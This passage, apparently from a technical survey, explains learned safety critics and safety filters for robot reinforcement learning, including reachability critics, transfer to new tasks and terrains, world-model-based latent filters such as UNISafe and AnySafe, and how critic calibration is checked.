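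The original policy had nearly always taken the same action in the same state, so the model couldn't separate the effect of the action from that of the state. For one of a quadrotor's four motors, the model got the direction of the effect wrong. Recalculating the margins on a new policy's data restored the coverage but made them 5 to 13 times larger. More random variation in the original actions worked better, raising coverage to 88–96% on quadrotor tasks. A learned critic probably needs similar variety in actions, which a filter tends to reduce.

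Training a policy through a filter can make it harder for the policy to learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes between treating the filter as part of the environment and treating it as part of the policy. When the filter is part of the environment, many proposed actions can lead to the same corrected action. They all have the same value, so the policy gets no signal about which way to improve. This stalled 4 of 10 training runs in one of Kushwaha and Biron's experiments, until they added a penalty for the size of the correction. Ju and colleagues use a similar penalty to bring the proposed actions closer to the filtered ones.

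### Does safety cost performance?

Adding a filter to a finished policy can certainly reduce its reward. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) limits the loss to

√2 · γA√δ / (1 − γ)²

where A is the largest advantage, meaning how much better or worse one action can be than the policy's average, and δ limits the KL divergence between the filtered and original policies. With γ = 0.99, A = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1,400, although the total return can't exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound also fails if the filter chooses an action that the original policy would never take, because the divergence is then infinite.

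A policy that learns with the filter in place can adapt to it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't lower the long-run return. The proof starts with the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the agent safe forever with certainty. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in this set. A perfect filter φ passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

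The best return using only safe actions satisfies

V(s) = max over safe a of ( r(s, a) + γE( V(s′) ) )

With the filter, the agent may propose anything, but the environment carries out φ(s, a):

V(s) = max over all a of ( r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE( V(s′) ) )

The filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions, so both equations range over the same choices and have the same solution. Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in the filtered one, and every training run stays safe. The agent has to keep the same filter after training.

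The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, which may earn less reward than an unsafe one. Suppose a dangerous route earns 10, a narrow but safe route 9, and a wide route 6. With a perfect filter, the agent learns to earn 9. If the critic wrongly scores the narrow route as dangerous, the agent earns 6 however long it trains. It then earns four points less than the dangerous route would, one because of the safety requirement and three because of the critic's error.

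"Sufficiently permissive" is therefore a demanding condition. The critic must recognise every unsafe action to keep the agent safe, and every safe action to preserve the return. Allowing the actions of one optimal safe policy would be enough to preserve the return, but nobody knows these in advance. The backup policy must also be safe wherever it takes over, and the filter must stay fixed during training, whereas Recovery RL keeps updating its critic. If the noise is unbounded, there may be no states from which safety is certain, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues describe their own critic as a practical estimate instead of a certificate, because of discounting and approximation errors.

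Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive around a circle inside walls. The first used a learned reachability critic. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car came to a safe stop within 100 steps. Over five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter had no violations. The critic-based filter had some, but fewer than an unfiltered learner or a standard constrained method. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final returns of both baselines.

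The returns support the theorem's practical conclusion, but the perfect safety record came from simulating each action, which requires an accurate simulator. The extended version of the paper, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), gives the critic-based filter's thresholds as 0.4 for the goal task and 0.1 for the circle task. Oh and colleagues chose these thresholds by comparing returns and violations at several values, rather than using the critic's zero level as the boundary. They also trained the backup policy beforehand for 2 million steps, 20 times the 100,000 steps of the goal task, and the violation counts exclude any failures during that training.

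## Transfer to new tasks, dynamics and environments

Designers often train a critic in one setting, such as a simulator, and use it in another. Four things can change in between: the agent's task, the dynamics, the sensors and the definition of failure. Each affects a different part of the recursion

Q(s, a) = 1 if s ∈ F, otherwise Q(s, a) = γE( Q(s′, a′) )

A new task changes the policy, which changes the next action a′ and the states the agent visits. New dynamics change the probability of each next state s′. Faulty or different sensors give the critic the wrong state s, and a new definition of failure changes the failure set F. The braking car illustrates all four changes. At 20 m/s, with full braking and the obstacle 30 metres ahead, its reachability value was +10 metres.

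| Change | Example | Critic's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The car now drives at 30 m/s, but training stopped at 20 m/s | An extrapolation | −15 |
| Dynamics | A wet road halves the braking force | +10 | −10 |
| Sensors | The sensor reads 30 metres when the obstacle is 15 metres away | +10 | −5 |
| Definition of failure | Coming within 12 metres of the obstacle now counts as failure | +10 | −2 |

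A new task affects a critic of the safest policy less than new dynamics or a new environment would. The best margin the car could keep doesn't depend on where it is going, so the old values stay correct, as long as training covered the states that the new task leads to. For a critic of one particular policy, a new task also changes the correct values.

### Pre-training where failures are tolerable

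Srinivasan and colleagues designed their 2020 method, SQRL, for transfer. The agent first learns an easy task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. It then learns a harder task while the safety critic trained in the first phase screens its actions.

During pre-training, the critic learns only from whether each state counts as a failure, which ends the episode. The agent collects data by taking actions that the critic scores just below a threshold ε, because these show where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies. The critic trains on recent runs of this filtered policy because, in data from the early, unskilled policy, even cautious actions would look dangerous if unsafe ones followed them.

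In the second phase, the policy proposes several actions and the filter discards those that score above ε. The agent samples one of the rest, favouring those more probable under the policy. If none is left, it takes the action with the lowest score. The policy's training objective also penalises high scores, with an adjustable weight. The published algorithm doesn't update the critic in this phase.

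Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated problems. In a navigation task with noisy actions, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long detour around them. A four-legged Minitaur robot learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then had to reach 0.4 m/s. A five-fingered hand learned to rotate a cube by 90 degrees and then had to rotate it by 135 degrees without dropping it.

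The navigating agent fell in about 1% of cases while learning. The Minitaur fell about 5% of the time, and an unconstrained learner fell roughly three times as often. SQRL also dropped the cube less often than any method it was compared with, but the unconstrained learner became better at rotating it.

In the navigation task, the agent took the detour with ε = 0.05 and went between the pits with ε = 0.2. Srinivasan and colleagues present the threshold ε as a way to set the acceptable risk, but, as in Recovery RL, it also determines how early the filter reacts. With this task's discount factor of 0.65, an exact critic would flag an inevitable failure at most six steps ahead with ε = 0.05 and at most three with ε = 0.2.

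The default discount factor for the other tasks was almost as low, at 0.7. A critic with such a low discount factor mostly predicts imminent falls, which depend more on the robot's balance than on its task. This probably makes transfer easier, but it also means we can learn little from the results about dangers that develop slowly.

### What the guarantee assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase keeps its discounted failure score below ε. They assume, among other things, that the critic is exact for every state and action it was trained on, and that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent meets later. They say they make these assumptions only for the analysis, not in the experiments.

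Assuming coverage amounts to assuming the transfer that the proof is supposed to establish. A robot that has only walked at 0.3 m/s has little data on the tilts and joint speeds that occur at 0.4 m/s, and the critic has to generalise to those states.

Coverage also isn't enough when the dynamics change, because the critic's score is defined with the transition probabilities of the pre-training environment, while the agent's safety depends on those of the new one. The same step from the same state may be safe on carpet but cause a fall on ice. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a change in dynamics by raising the friction of the Minitaur's feet by 25%, and they report that the method still worked. This was a mild test, however, because a more slippery floor would usually be more dangerous.

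Even with an exact critic and full coverage, a low discounted score doesn't guarantee a low chance of failure. With γ = 0.7, an agent can keep its score just under the default threshold of 0.1 and still have a 99% chance of failing within a 100-step episode of the cube task.

A critic can also lack data on the actions it has to score. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes critics that learn only from a safety policy's behaviour. If that policy never grasps a bag, the critic has no examples of dragging the bag along a table, but a filter has to score such actions. SQRL partly avoids this problem because its critic learns from a filtered task policy.

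### Pre-trained critics and monitors on unseen tasks

Later tests on robot arms suggest that signs of failure only partly carry over to new tasks. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor, was trained on seven tasks from a standard set of ten and tested on the other three. All the methods compared performed similarly on the unseen tasks, with ReAP modestly ahead of the next best. The alarm thresholds were set using runs of the unseen tasks, so the results don't show transfer without new data.

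*ActProbe* (2026) moved a failure detector from one robot policy to another without retraining. Across six categories of kitchen task, a failed run scored higher than a successful one between 58.1% and 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector had learned something that both policies share, but a filter that relied on it would make many mistakes.

With further training, a pre-trained critic may even end up worse than one trained from scratch. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) trained a critic for task success, not safety, on 64 tasks and then continued training it on unseen scenes and objects. At first it performed much better than a critic trained from scratch. After one round of further training this advantage was gone, and after that the pre-trained critic performed worse. The paper suggests that the network may have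 lost some of its ability to learn, but does not establish the cause.

Safety may also transfer badly because safe behaviour is more sensitive to changes in the task. Slutzky and Slor (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, study linear systems with quadratic costs, where the best controller for each task can be calculated. They prove that in many cases a small change in the task can require a larger change in a controller that must withstand disturbances than in one that need not. A learner would then need examples of more tasks to learn safe behaviour than to learn the tasks alone. The proof concerns controllers, so it doesn't rule out a critic that transfers well.

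### Critics that rely on a model of the dynamics

To judge an action, a filter must estimate how safe the next state will be. Ju and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. In one, the simulator's standard physics model predicts the next state, and the critic scores that state. In the other, the critic predicts the next state's safety directly from the current state and action.

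In both versions a higher score means safer, and the filter limits how fast the score may fall. In one step, it may lose at most half of its distance above a threshold of 0.5. If the proposed action would break this rule, the filter shifts it in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest. For the state-only critic, this direction comes from the chain rule:

effect of the action on safety = (effect of the state on safety) × (effect of the action on the next state)

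The second factor comes from the physics model. If the model gets its sign wrong, the filter makes the action more dangerous. For example, a robot tipping to the left on level ground can right itself by pushing down with its left legs. On a slippery slope, the same push might make the left feet slide away and the robot tip further. A filter with a model of level ground would then increase the push. Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor model had an error of this kind, in the direction of one motor's effect.

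The model can also put the predicted score on the wrong side of the filter's limit. In one of Ju and colleagues' runs, on uneven ground with strong pushes, the predicted score dropped to about 0.5 while the score of the state the robot actually reached stayed close to 1, so the filter changed the robot's actions unnecessarily. They warn that the opposite error would hide an imminent fall, although their example shows only a false alarm.

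The critic that takes both the state and the action as input had higher success rates and returns than the state-only critic under strong pushes and on uneven ground, averaged over five training runs. It was also slightly better under light action noise, but the state-only critic did better under heavy noise. Ju and colleagues attribute the heavy-noise result to the state-action critic's direct dependence on the action.

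A safety critic that takes the action as an input still depends on the dynamics. If it was trained on simulated robots with varied masses, joints and contacts, its score is an average over those variations. Outside their range the score can be wrong, and engineers can't correct it by entering a new friction value, as they could with a dynamics model.

The critic, trained on flat terrain, missed more failures on uneven terrain. In tests with pushes, it scored 8% of failing episodes as safe on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground. False alarms didn't increase. Ju and colleagues also report accuracies of only 62% and 58% for these tests, which are hard to reconcile with such low error rates, so the increase is more informative than the rates.

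### One critic for many terrains

A designer can also train on more varied data so that fewer situations are new. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) trained a single distributional critic for a four-legged ANYmal robot on stairs, slopes and obstacles of many difficulty levels. The cost combined excessive tilt, legs folded too close to the body, and contact of the thighs or shanks with the ground. Different terrains can lead to the same dangerous posture, so a shared critic can pool their data.

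One method uses the critic to choose training conditions instead of filtering actions. After each episode, the learner averages the critic's conditional value at risk (CVaR) over all the states visited. Terrains with high averages then appear more often in training, as do random events, such as pushes, from risky episodes. The policy's reward doesn't change, and the critic is discarded before deployment.

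The critic ranked states fairly well on the kinds of terrain used in training. The 10% of states with the highest scores included 69% of all the states that were followed by a body collision within two seconds. This result doesn't show that the scores would hold on unfamiliar terrain.

The evidence that the shared critic itself helped is weaker. Policies trained with it succeeded in 93.1% of simulated episodes, compared with 91.4% when Ovinnikov and colleagues replaced its predictions with the worst costs recently recorded on each terrain. The difference of 1.7 percentage points had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across six training runs.

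The policies transferred to real robots. When crossing a 25-centimetre step, the robot hit its shanks in 10.7% of crossings, compared with 29.0% for policies trained with a curriculum based on learning progress. Each figure comes from 300 crossings with three separately trained policies. In a separate staircase test, a standard policy had shank collisions in 33 of 50 trials and the new one had none. The critic was no longer in use during these tests, so they only test the policy.

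### A guarantee for unseen rooms

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) requires something weaker than full coverage. It trains a robot in two stages to navigate indoors using camera images. In "Sim", the robot practises in randomly furnished rooms where collisions don't matter, and learns a task policy, a backup policy and a reachability critic. In "Lab", it practises in rooms like those where it will work, with the critic's filter always on. This stage keeps the safety networks fixed and adjusts only the distribution of a random input that makes the task policy choose different routes.

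The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a learned system can do on new cases than on its training cases. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N Lab rooms,

success rate in new rooms ≥ success rate in Lab rooms − √( ( KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ) / 2N )

P₀ and P are the distributions of the random input before and after Lab training, so the penalty grows with the amount of adjustment. The same bound applies to the share of runs without a collision. With δ = 0.01, the value that Hsu and colleagues used, the penalty is at least 20 percentage points for 100 rooms and 7 points for 1,000. They report a slightly tighter version of the bound. With 1,000 rooms, the results for safety were:

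| Lab setting | Runs without a collision: guaranteed | Measured in new simulated rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Sim | 91% | 95% |
| Higher minimum speeds | 84% | 89% |
| Robot must arrive facing a set direction | 88% | 94% |
| More tightly packed furniture | 63% | 71% |
| Realistic room layouts | 71% | 79% |

The guarantee held in every setting, but in realistic rooms it allows a collision in 29% of runs. It applies to the average over rooms, so the robot may still collide every time in a particular room. It also covers the behaviour of the whole system, so it holds no matter how inaccurate the critic's individual scores are.

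Most importantly, the new rooms must come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms, so the bound doesn't cover different kinds of room. Hsu and colleagues' Lab was a simulation, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to their real robot. They argue that it remains useful if the shift from simulation to reality is slight.

The robot made three runs in each of ten real indoor locations chosen to resemble the Lab rooms. It avoided collisions in 26 of the 30 runs, compared with 20 for SQRL. Even if the runs were independent, this result would be compatible with a true collision-avoidance rate anywhere from about 69% to 96%.

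The critic itself also transferred better than those of SQRL and Recovery RL, which learn from collisions alone. Across the five settings, it reduced collisions during Lab training by 4% to 77%. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to learning from near misses, which gave the critic a wider danger zone around obstacles. If the figures follow the order of the settings, the 4% reduction came in the setting with higher speeds, the only one that changed how the robot moves.

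In new rooms, the best boundary was above the critic's zero level. In the realistic rooms, the robot reached its goal safely in 68% of runs when the backup policy took over at a predicted margin of 0.05, 79% at 0.10, and 76% at 0.15. At higher thresholds, the backup policy sometimes steered the robot away from its goal and into tight spaces.

### The shifts that remain untested

These studies, mostly in simulation, cover somewhat harder versions of a known task, stronger pushes, uneven ground, extra grip and new rooms of a familiar kind. None of them isolates the effect of a sensor change on a critic. Ovinnikov and colleagues doubled the noise in their policy's observations, but their critic received noise-free data from the simulator. Hsu and colleagues varied the camera's angle during training without testing it separately. The tests of λ-Reachability on a real humanoid changed the sensors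 and the dynamics together, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the higher false-safe rate. For critics that work inside a learned simulator, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) notes that the assurance holds only with respect to the data used to build the simulator and its failure classifier.

There is even less evidence about changes in the definition of failure. In theory, if the designer requires c metres more clearance everywhere, a reachability critic only needs its threshold raised by c, because every margin falls by c and so does the reachability value. A critic that estimates failure probability has to be retrained, because its labels of 0 and 1 don't record the clearance.

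Adding a new kind of failure is harder. Suppose one critic scores states under the policy that best avoids pedestrians, and another under the policy that best avoids walls. If a car can avoid a pedestrian only by swerving and a wall only by going straight, both critics score its state as safe, even though it can't avoid both. The lower of the two scores is then too optimistic. It would be correct if both critics evaluated the same fixed policy in a predictable world.

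The definition of failure can leave out unwanted behaviour. In Ovinnikov and colleagues' robot experiments, the cost didn't include scuffing the feet, and the policy that hit its shanks least often scuffed its feet 29 times per 100 crossings on average, twice as often as the policy from the learning-progress curriculum. *AnySafe* (2025) makes the safety constraint an input to the filter, so users can change it while the robot is running. The critic then has to generalise across constraints as well as states.

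## Critics trained inside a learned world model

Some failures, such as a spilled bag of sweets, a torn cloth or a toppled pile of dishes, are easy to recognise in a photograph but hard to define as an equation. To train a reachability critic for such a failure, an engineer needs a safety margin for every state and a simulator that predicts how objects like soft bags and loose sweets move, and usually has neither. Training on the real robot would mean causing the failure repeatedly.

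*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, replaces the simulator with a world model learned from recorded camera images and actions. The critic practises on futures that the world model imagines, so training it causes no further real spills. The result is a latent safety filter, named after the latent state, a compressed version of what the robot's sensors show. (Researchers have also applied the idea to the internal states of language models.)

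### From images to a safety margin

The filter has four learned parts:

1. The encoder turns the camera images and the robot's own position readings into a latent state z.
2. The latent dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action.
3. The failure classifier gives each latent state a safety margin ℓ(z). It learns from images that people have labelled as safe or as failures.
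4. The critic learns V(z), the worst margin still to come, from the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues. The classifier supplies the margins and the dynamics model supplies the next states.

The classifier's loss is max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) for a safe image and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) for a failure. The positive constant δ prevents the classifier from scoring every state as 0. The loss is zero once a safe image scores at least δ or a failure scores at most −δ, so the score is a poor measure of how close a safe state is to failure. Discounting also tends to make the critic rate distant failures as safe.

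Each imagined run starts from a recorded observation, because an arbitrary list of numbers may not correspond to any real situation. In one test, Nakamura and colleagues also stopped each run after 25 steps, before the predictions could drift too far. While the robot operates, the filter predicts the state one step after the proposed action. If the critic's score for that state is too low, a safety policy takes over.

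The encoder limits what the critic can distinguish. If a full bag and an empty one have the same latent state, the critic gives them the same score, so a filter that protects the full bag must also restrict the empty one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures this unnecessary caution. It compares three ways of using safety labels: adding them after the world model is finished, including them in the world model's training, and using them to train a separate encoder.

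### Tests with a car, blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the critic on a problem with a known solution, computed on a grid. A simulated car moving at 1 m/s had to avoid a disc with a radius of 0.5 metres, and the world model learned from 2,000 runs with random steering. Judged against the grid solution, the image-based critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4%, compared with 5% for a critic that knew the car's true position. The image-based critic was slightly more cautious, with false alarms in 2.7% of safe states instead of 1.0%.

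In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so distance to the nearest obstacle would have been the wrong safety margin. In one recorded failure, the critic flagged step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged only the end of the run, at step 28, when they had fallen.

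The table gives the results from 50 starting positions. The second and third filters use the same world model and classifier, but their critic learns the discounted failure probability from Srinivasan and colleagues.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Failure probability, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Failure probability, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
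| Reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The reachability filter had the best results, although with 50 runs the difference between 20% and 28% could be due to chance. The failure-probability filter was very sensitive to its threshold.

In the hardware test, a Franka robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data were 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 careful grasps and 150 spills. Nakamura and colleagues then trained a deliberately bad task policy on demonstrations in which someone lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. With a normal bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. The filter didn't hinder a good task policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

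The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to Skittles bags, but that the dynamics model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

### Invented escapes

A world model can predict an escape that doesn't exist when it simulates situations outside its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a car that must avoid two regions, one of which no recorded run entered. When the world model simulates the car driving into that region, it predicts that the car will suddenly jump to a safe place elsewhere on the map.

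The critic's recursion makes such errors more harmful because it scores each state by the best available action. Suppose a tower of blocks is certain to fall, and the world model predicts this correctly for 99 of 100 actions but wrongly predicts that the tower will stand for the other one. The maximum over actions selects the wrong prediction, so the critic scores the tower as safe. The safety policy learns to choose that action, and bootstrapping carries the false score back to earlier states.

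Missing data can also make the critic too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the car's training data, the critic scored a state as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash, because the world model couldn't predict what a right turn would do.

### Counting unfamiliar steps as failures

Seo and colleagues deal with invented escapes by adding unfamiliar steps to the failure set. Their method, UNISafe, trains an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state. Each network k outputs a Gaussian distribution f_k, and their disagreement is

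u = H( average of the f_k ) − average of H( f_k )

where H(f) = −log ∫ f(z)² dz measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term includes both noise and disagreement, and the second subtracts the noise that each network predicts on its own. Suppose two networks' predictions are one unit apart. If each has a standard deviation of 1, u is only 0.12, because noise could easily account for the gap. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1, u is 0.69.

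The measure applies to the state and action together. Checking only whether the predicted state is familiar would miss invented escapes, because they lead to familiar states.

Nobody has labelled examples of every unfamiliar situation, so Seo and colleagues set the threshold from familiar ones. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a threshold on held-out data. For the car, it works as follows:

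1. Set aside 500 recorded runs.
2. For each run, find the value that 95% of its disagreement scores stay below.
3. Sort these 500 values and take the 476th smallest as the threshold ε.

With at least 95% probability, a new run from the same source will then exceed ε in no more than 5% of its steps. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar steps go undetected.

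The new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

with κ a positive constant. It is negative if the classifier sees a failure or the disagreement exceeds ε. The critic learns from this margin with the same recursion, so it also gives a low score to states from which the robot can't avoid an unfamiliar step. If even the safety policy's action exceeds the threshold, the robot stops and waits for help.

### What the added caution gained and cost

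In one car test, the training data contained 1,000 safe runs and no failures. UNISafe's critic still had a false-safe rate of 5%, and it recognised 93% of the safe states. A version that checked only the predicted state had a false-safe rate of 44%. Calibrating ε mattered just as much, because raising it by 0.3 increased UNISafe's false-safe rate to 56%.

In another test, the data contained 1,000 careful runs and 50 random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. UNISafe reduced the false-safe rate from 30% to 5%. From 181 difficult starting states, its safety policy avoided the obstacle 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the plain latent filter. With 500 random runs in the data, the two critics were equally accurate.

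A harder simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Not finished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Conservative critic, no uncertainty estimate | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
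| UNISafe, noise counted as disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the plain filter, but it overrode the task policy about five times as often. Counting noise as disagreement prevented slightly more failures but left many more runs unfinished. The conservative critic, which lowers the scores of unusual actions without estimating uncertainty, overrode the task policy on more than half of the steps and prevented no failures overall.

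With another task policy, trained by imitation, the plain latent filter raised the failure rate from 44% (no filter) to 51%. UNISafe reduced it to 15%, but 28% of the runs didn't finish.

Seo and colleagues also had a real robot arm play Jenga, using 720 recorded runs, 90 of them failures. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the plain filter. Because they replayed only failures, the test doesn't measure how often a filter would block a good move.

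### Adapting to observed errors

An ensemble's predictions can agree and still be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal showed this with a car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, so UNISafe reacted too late and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal instead use an error that the robot can observe. At each step, the world model predicts a latent state ẑ, and the encoder then computes the actual latent state z from the new image. The distance between them shows how wrong the prediction was. To judge the next action, the filter takes the lowest score anywhere near the predicted state:

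V̄ = min of V(z) over all z within distance q of ẑ

The radius q is a quantile of the errors observed so far, and the filter adjusts the quantile after each step:

α_new = α_old + λ(α_target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and α is the share of past errors larger than the radius. With a target of 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α by 0.04, which widens the search, and any other step raises α by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one error in five exceeds the radius. A cap, calibrated on separate runs, stops the search from spreading too far.

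In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the adapted score fell, and the safety policy steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal also prove an upper bound on how often the error can exceed the radius, but the bound is loose. With their settings for a simulated robot arm, the error could exceed the radius in up to 47% of the steps of a 100-step run. The bound applies to errors in the latent state, so it doesn't limit how often the robot fails.

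The simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When Cao and Bansal changed the world model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, because its disagreement measure kept exceeding the threshold. The adaptive filter completed the most runs and had far fewer failures than the plain latent filter.

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed successful and failed throws in 480 runs. When the arm jerked the dustpan suddenly, the adaptive filter and UNISafe both prevented many failures. When the images arrived ten frames (two thirds of a second) late, the adaptive filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter.

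The adaptive filter can respond to a change only after a prediction has gone wrong, which is too late if the first surprising step causes the failure. It takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, though this was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times per second. The search can also include latent states that don't correspond to any real situation, and the critic's score means little for those states.

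### Choosing the failure set at run time

Each filter described so far learns a single definition of failure. *AnySafe*, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, lets the user specify a failure with a picture, such as one of sweets lying in a part of the table that should stay clear. The critic takes the encoded picture as an extra input, and the margin falls as the current state becomes more similar to it. During training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the picture. Conformal prediction then sets how similar a state must be to the picture to count as a failure.

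In a car test with 50 different pictures, relying on similarity between raw latent states led to a false-safe rate of 48%. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained another network to make similarity reflect the distance between the objects shown, which reduced the rate to 8%. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle had a rate of 4%, so the more flexible filter was somewhat less accurate.

When a real robot swept sweets across a table, the filter kept them out of the forbidden region in more than 98% of states. In a separate test, Agrawal and colleagues trained three fixed filters for three regions and then specified a new region between two of them. AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the fixed filters did. However, the method has been shown to work only for pictures from the world model's training data. The similarity network also learned from object positions, so it would probably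 not handle a picture of a torn cloth correctly.

Describing failures in language would be more convenient. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a critic to follow instructions such as "avoid the milk box". They used a physics simulator that supplied exact distances, not a learned world model. The critic's input came from π0.5, a robot model that processes images and text together.

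To test whether the filter followed the instruction, Tabbara and colleagues steered a robot first towards the object it had to avoid, then towards one it was allowed to touch. In a separate stacking task, the instruction named the next block to pick up. They repeated the tests with objects or colours that the critic had not seen in training:

| Task | Result | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing a block | Hit the forbidden object | 26% | 52% |
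| | Touched the permitted object | 74% | 60% |
| Wiping a table | Hit the forbidden object | 38% | 56% |
| | Touched the permitted object | 56% | 70% |
| Stacking three blocks | Picked them up in the right order | 80% | 82% |
| Stacking four blocks | Picked them up in the right order | 64% | 44% |

New colours made no difference with three blocks, but in the grabbing task the robot hit new forbidden objects almost as often as it touched permitted ones, so the filter hardly distinguished between them. With familiar objects, the filter reduced collisions in the grabbing task from 76% to 46%, but it also reduced task success from 100% to 40%.

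To cover any failure a user can describe, a critic would also need labels for those failures. Tabbara and colleagues asked 11 vision-language models to judge 250 images of failures and 250 safe ones. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56% of the failures. Newer models may do better, but a critic trained on labels from these models would learn to treat many failures as safe.

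### Can the uncertainty estimate be trusted?

UNISafe's ensemble learns from the same recordings as the world model, so both can be wrong in the same situations. The slippery zone is one example, and *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a more general problem. The study used four simulated tasks, such as making a cheetah run, to test the type of world model that UNISafe uses. The researchers had the model predict 50 steps ahead from the states with the highest disagreement, then carried out the same actions in the simulator to measure the true error.

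The ensemble's disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the error in the body's position kept growing. The imagined runs had drifted back to situations common in the training data, where the ensemble agreed. A model that used measured positions instead of images had unstable predictions and high disagreement. The image-based models also predicted too much reward, probably because the familiar situations were mostly successful. A safety critic could similarly underestimate the probability of failure if most of its recordings were safe.

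The recursion gives UNISafe some protection because it keeps the lowest margin in each imagined run. If the first unfamiliar step exceeds the threshold, the run counts as a failure even if every later step looks familiar. The protection fails if the world model goes wrong gradually, with each step below the threshold. Seo and colleagues stop imagined runs after 20 or 30 steps, which leaves less time for errors to build up.

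Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem, and that the world models themselves may have to change. Cao and Bansal compare predictions with new images, which provides evidence beyond the world model's own predictions, but the comparison still depends on a learned encoder. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar scene to the latent state that the world model predicted, the measured error is zero and the filter doesn't become more cautious.

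## Checking the estimates

An engineer can check a safety critic by scoring many states, running the policy from each one and recording which runs end in failure. If the critic only sorts states into safe and dangerous, two error rates summarise the result. The false-safe rate is the share of failing states that the critic scored as safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe states that it scored as dangerous. The false-safe rate is different from the share of states scored as safe that lead to failure. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test states lead to failure, and the critic misses 50 of them without raising any false alarms. Its false-safe rate is 50%, but only about 0.5% of the states it scored as safe lead to failure. Statistical guarantees usually limit the second figure, which can look reassuring simply because dangerous states are rare.

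### Good rankings, wrong probabilities

If the score is a failure probability, states that score about 0.2 should lead to failure about 20% of the time. To test this, the engineer sorts the states into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the observed share of failures. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, and a calibrated critic's points lie on the diagonal. Here is an invented example with 1,000 states:

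| Stated failure probability | States | Failures | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 700 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

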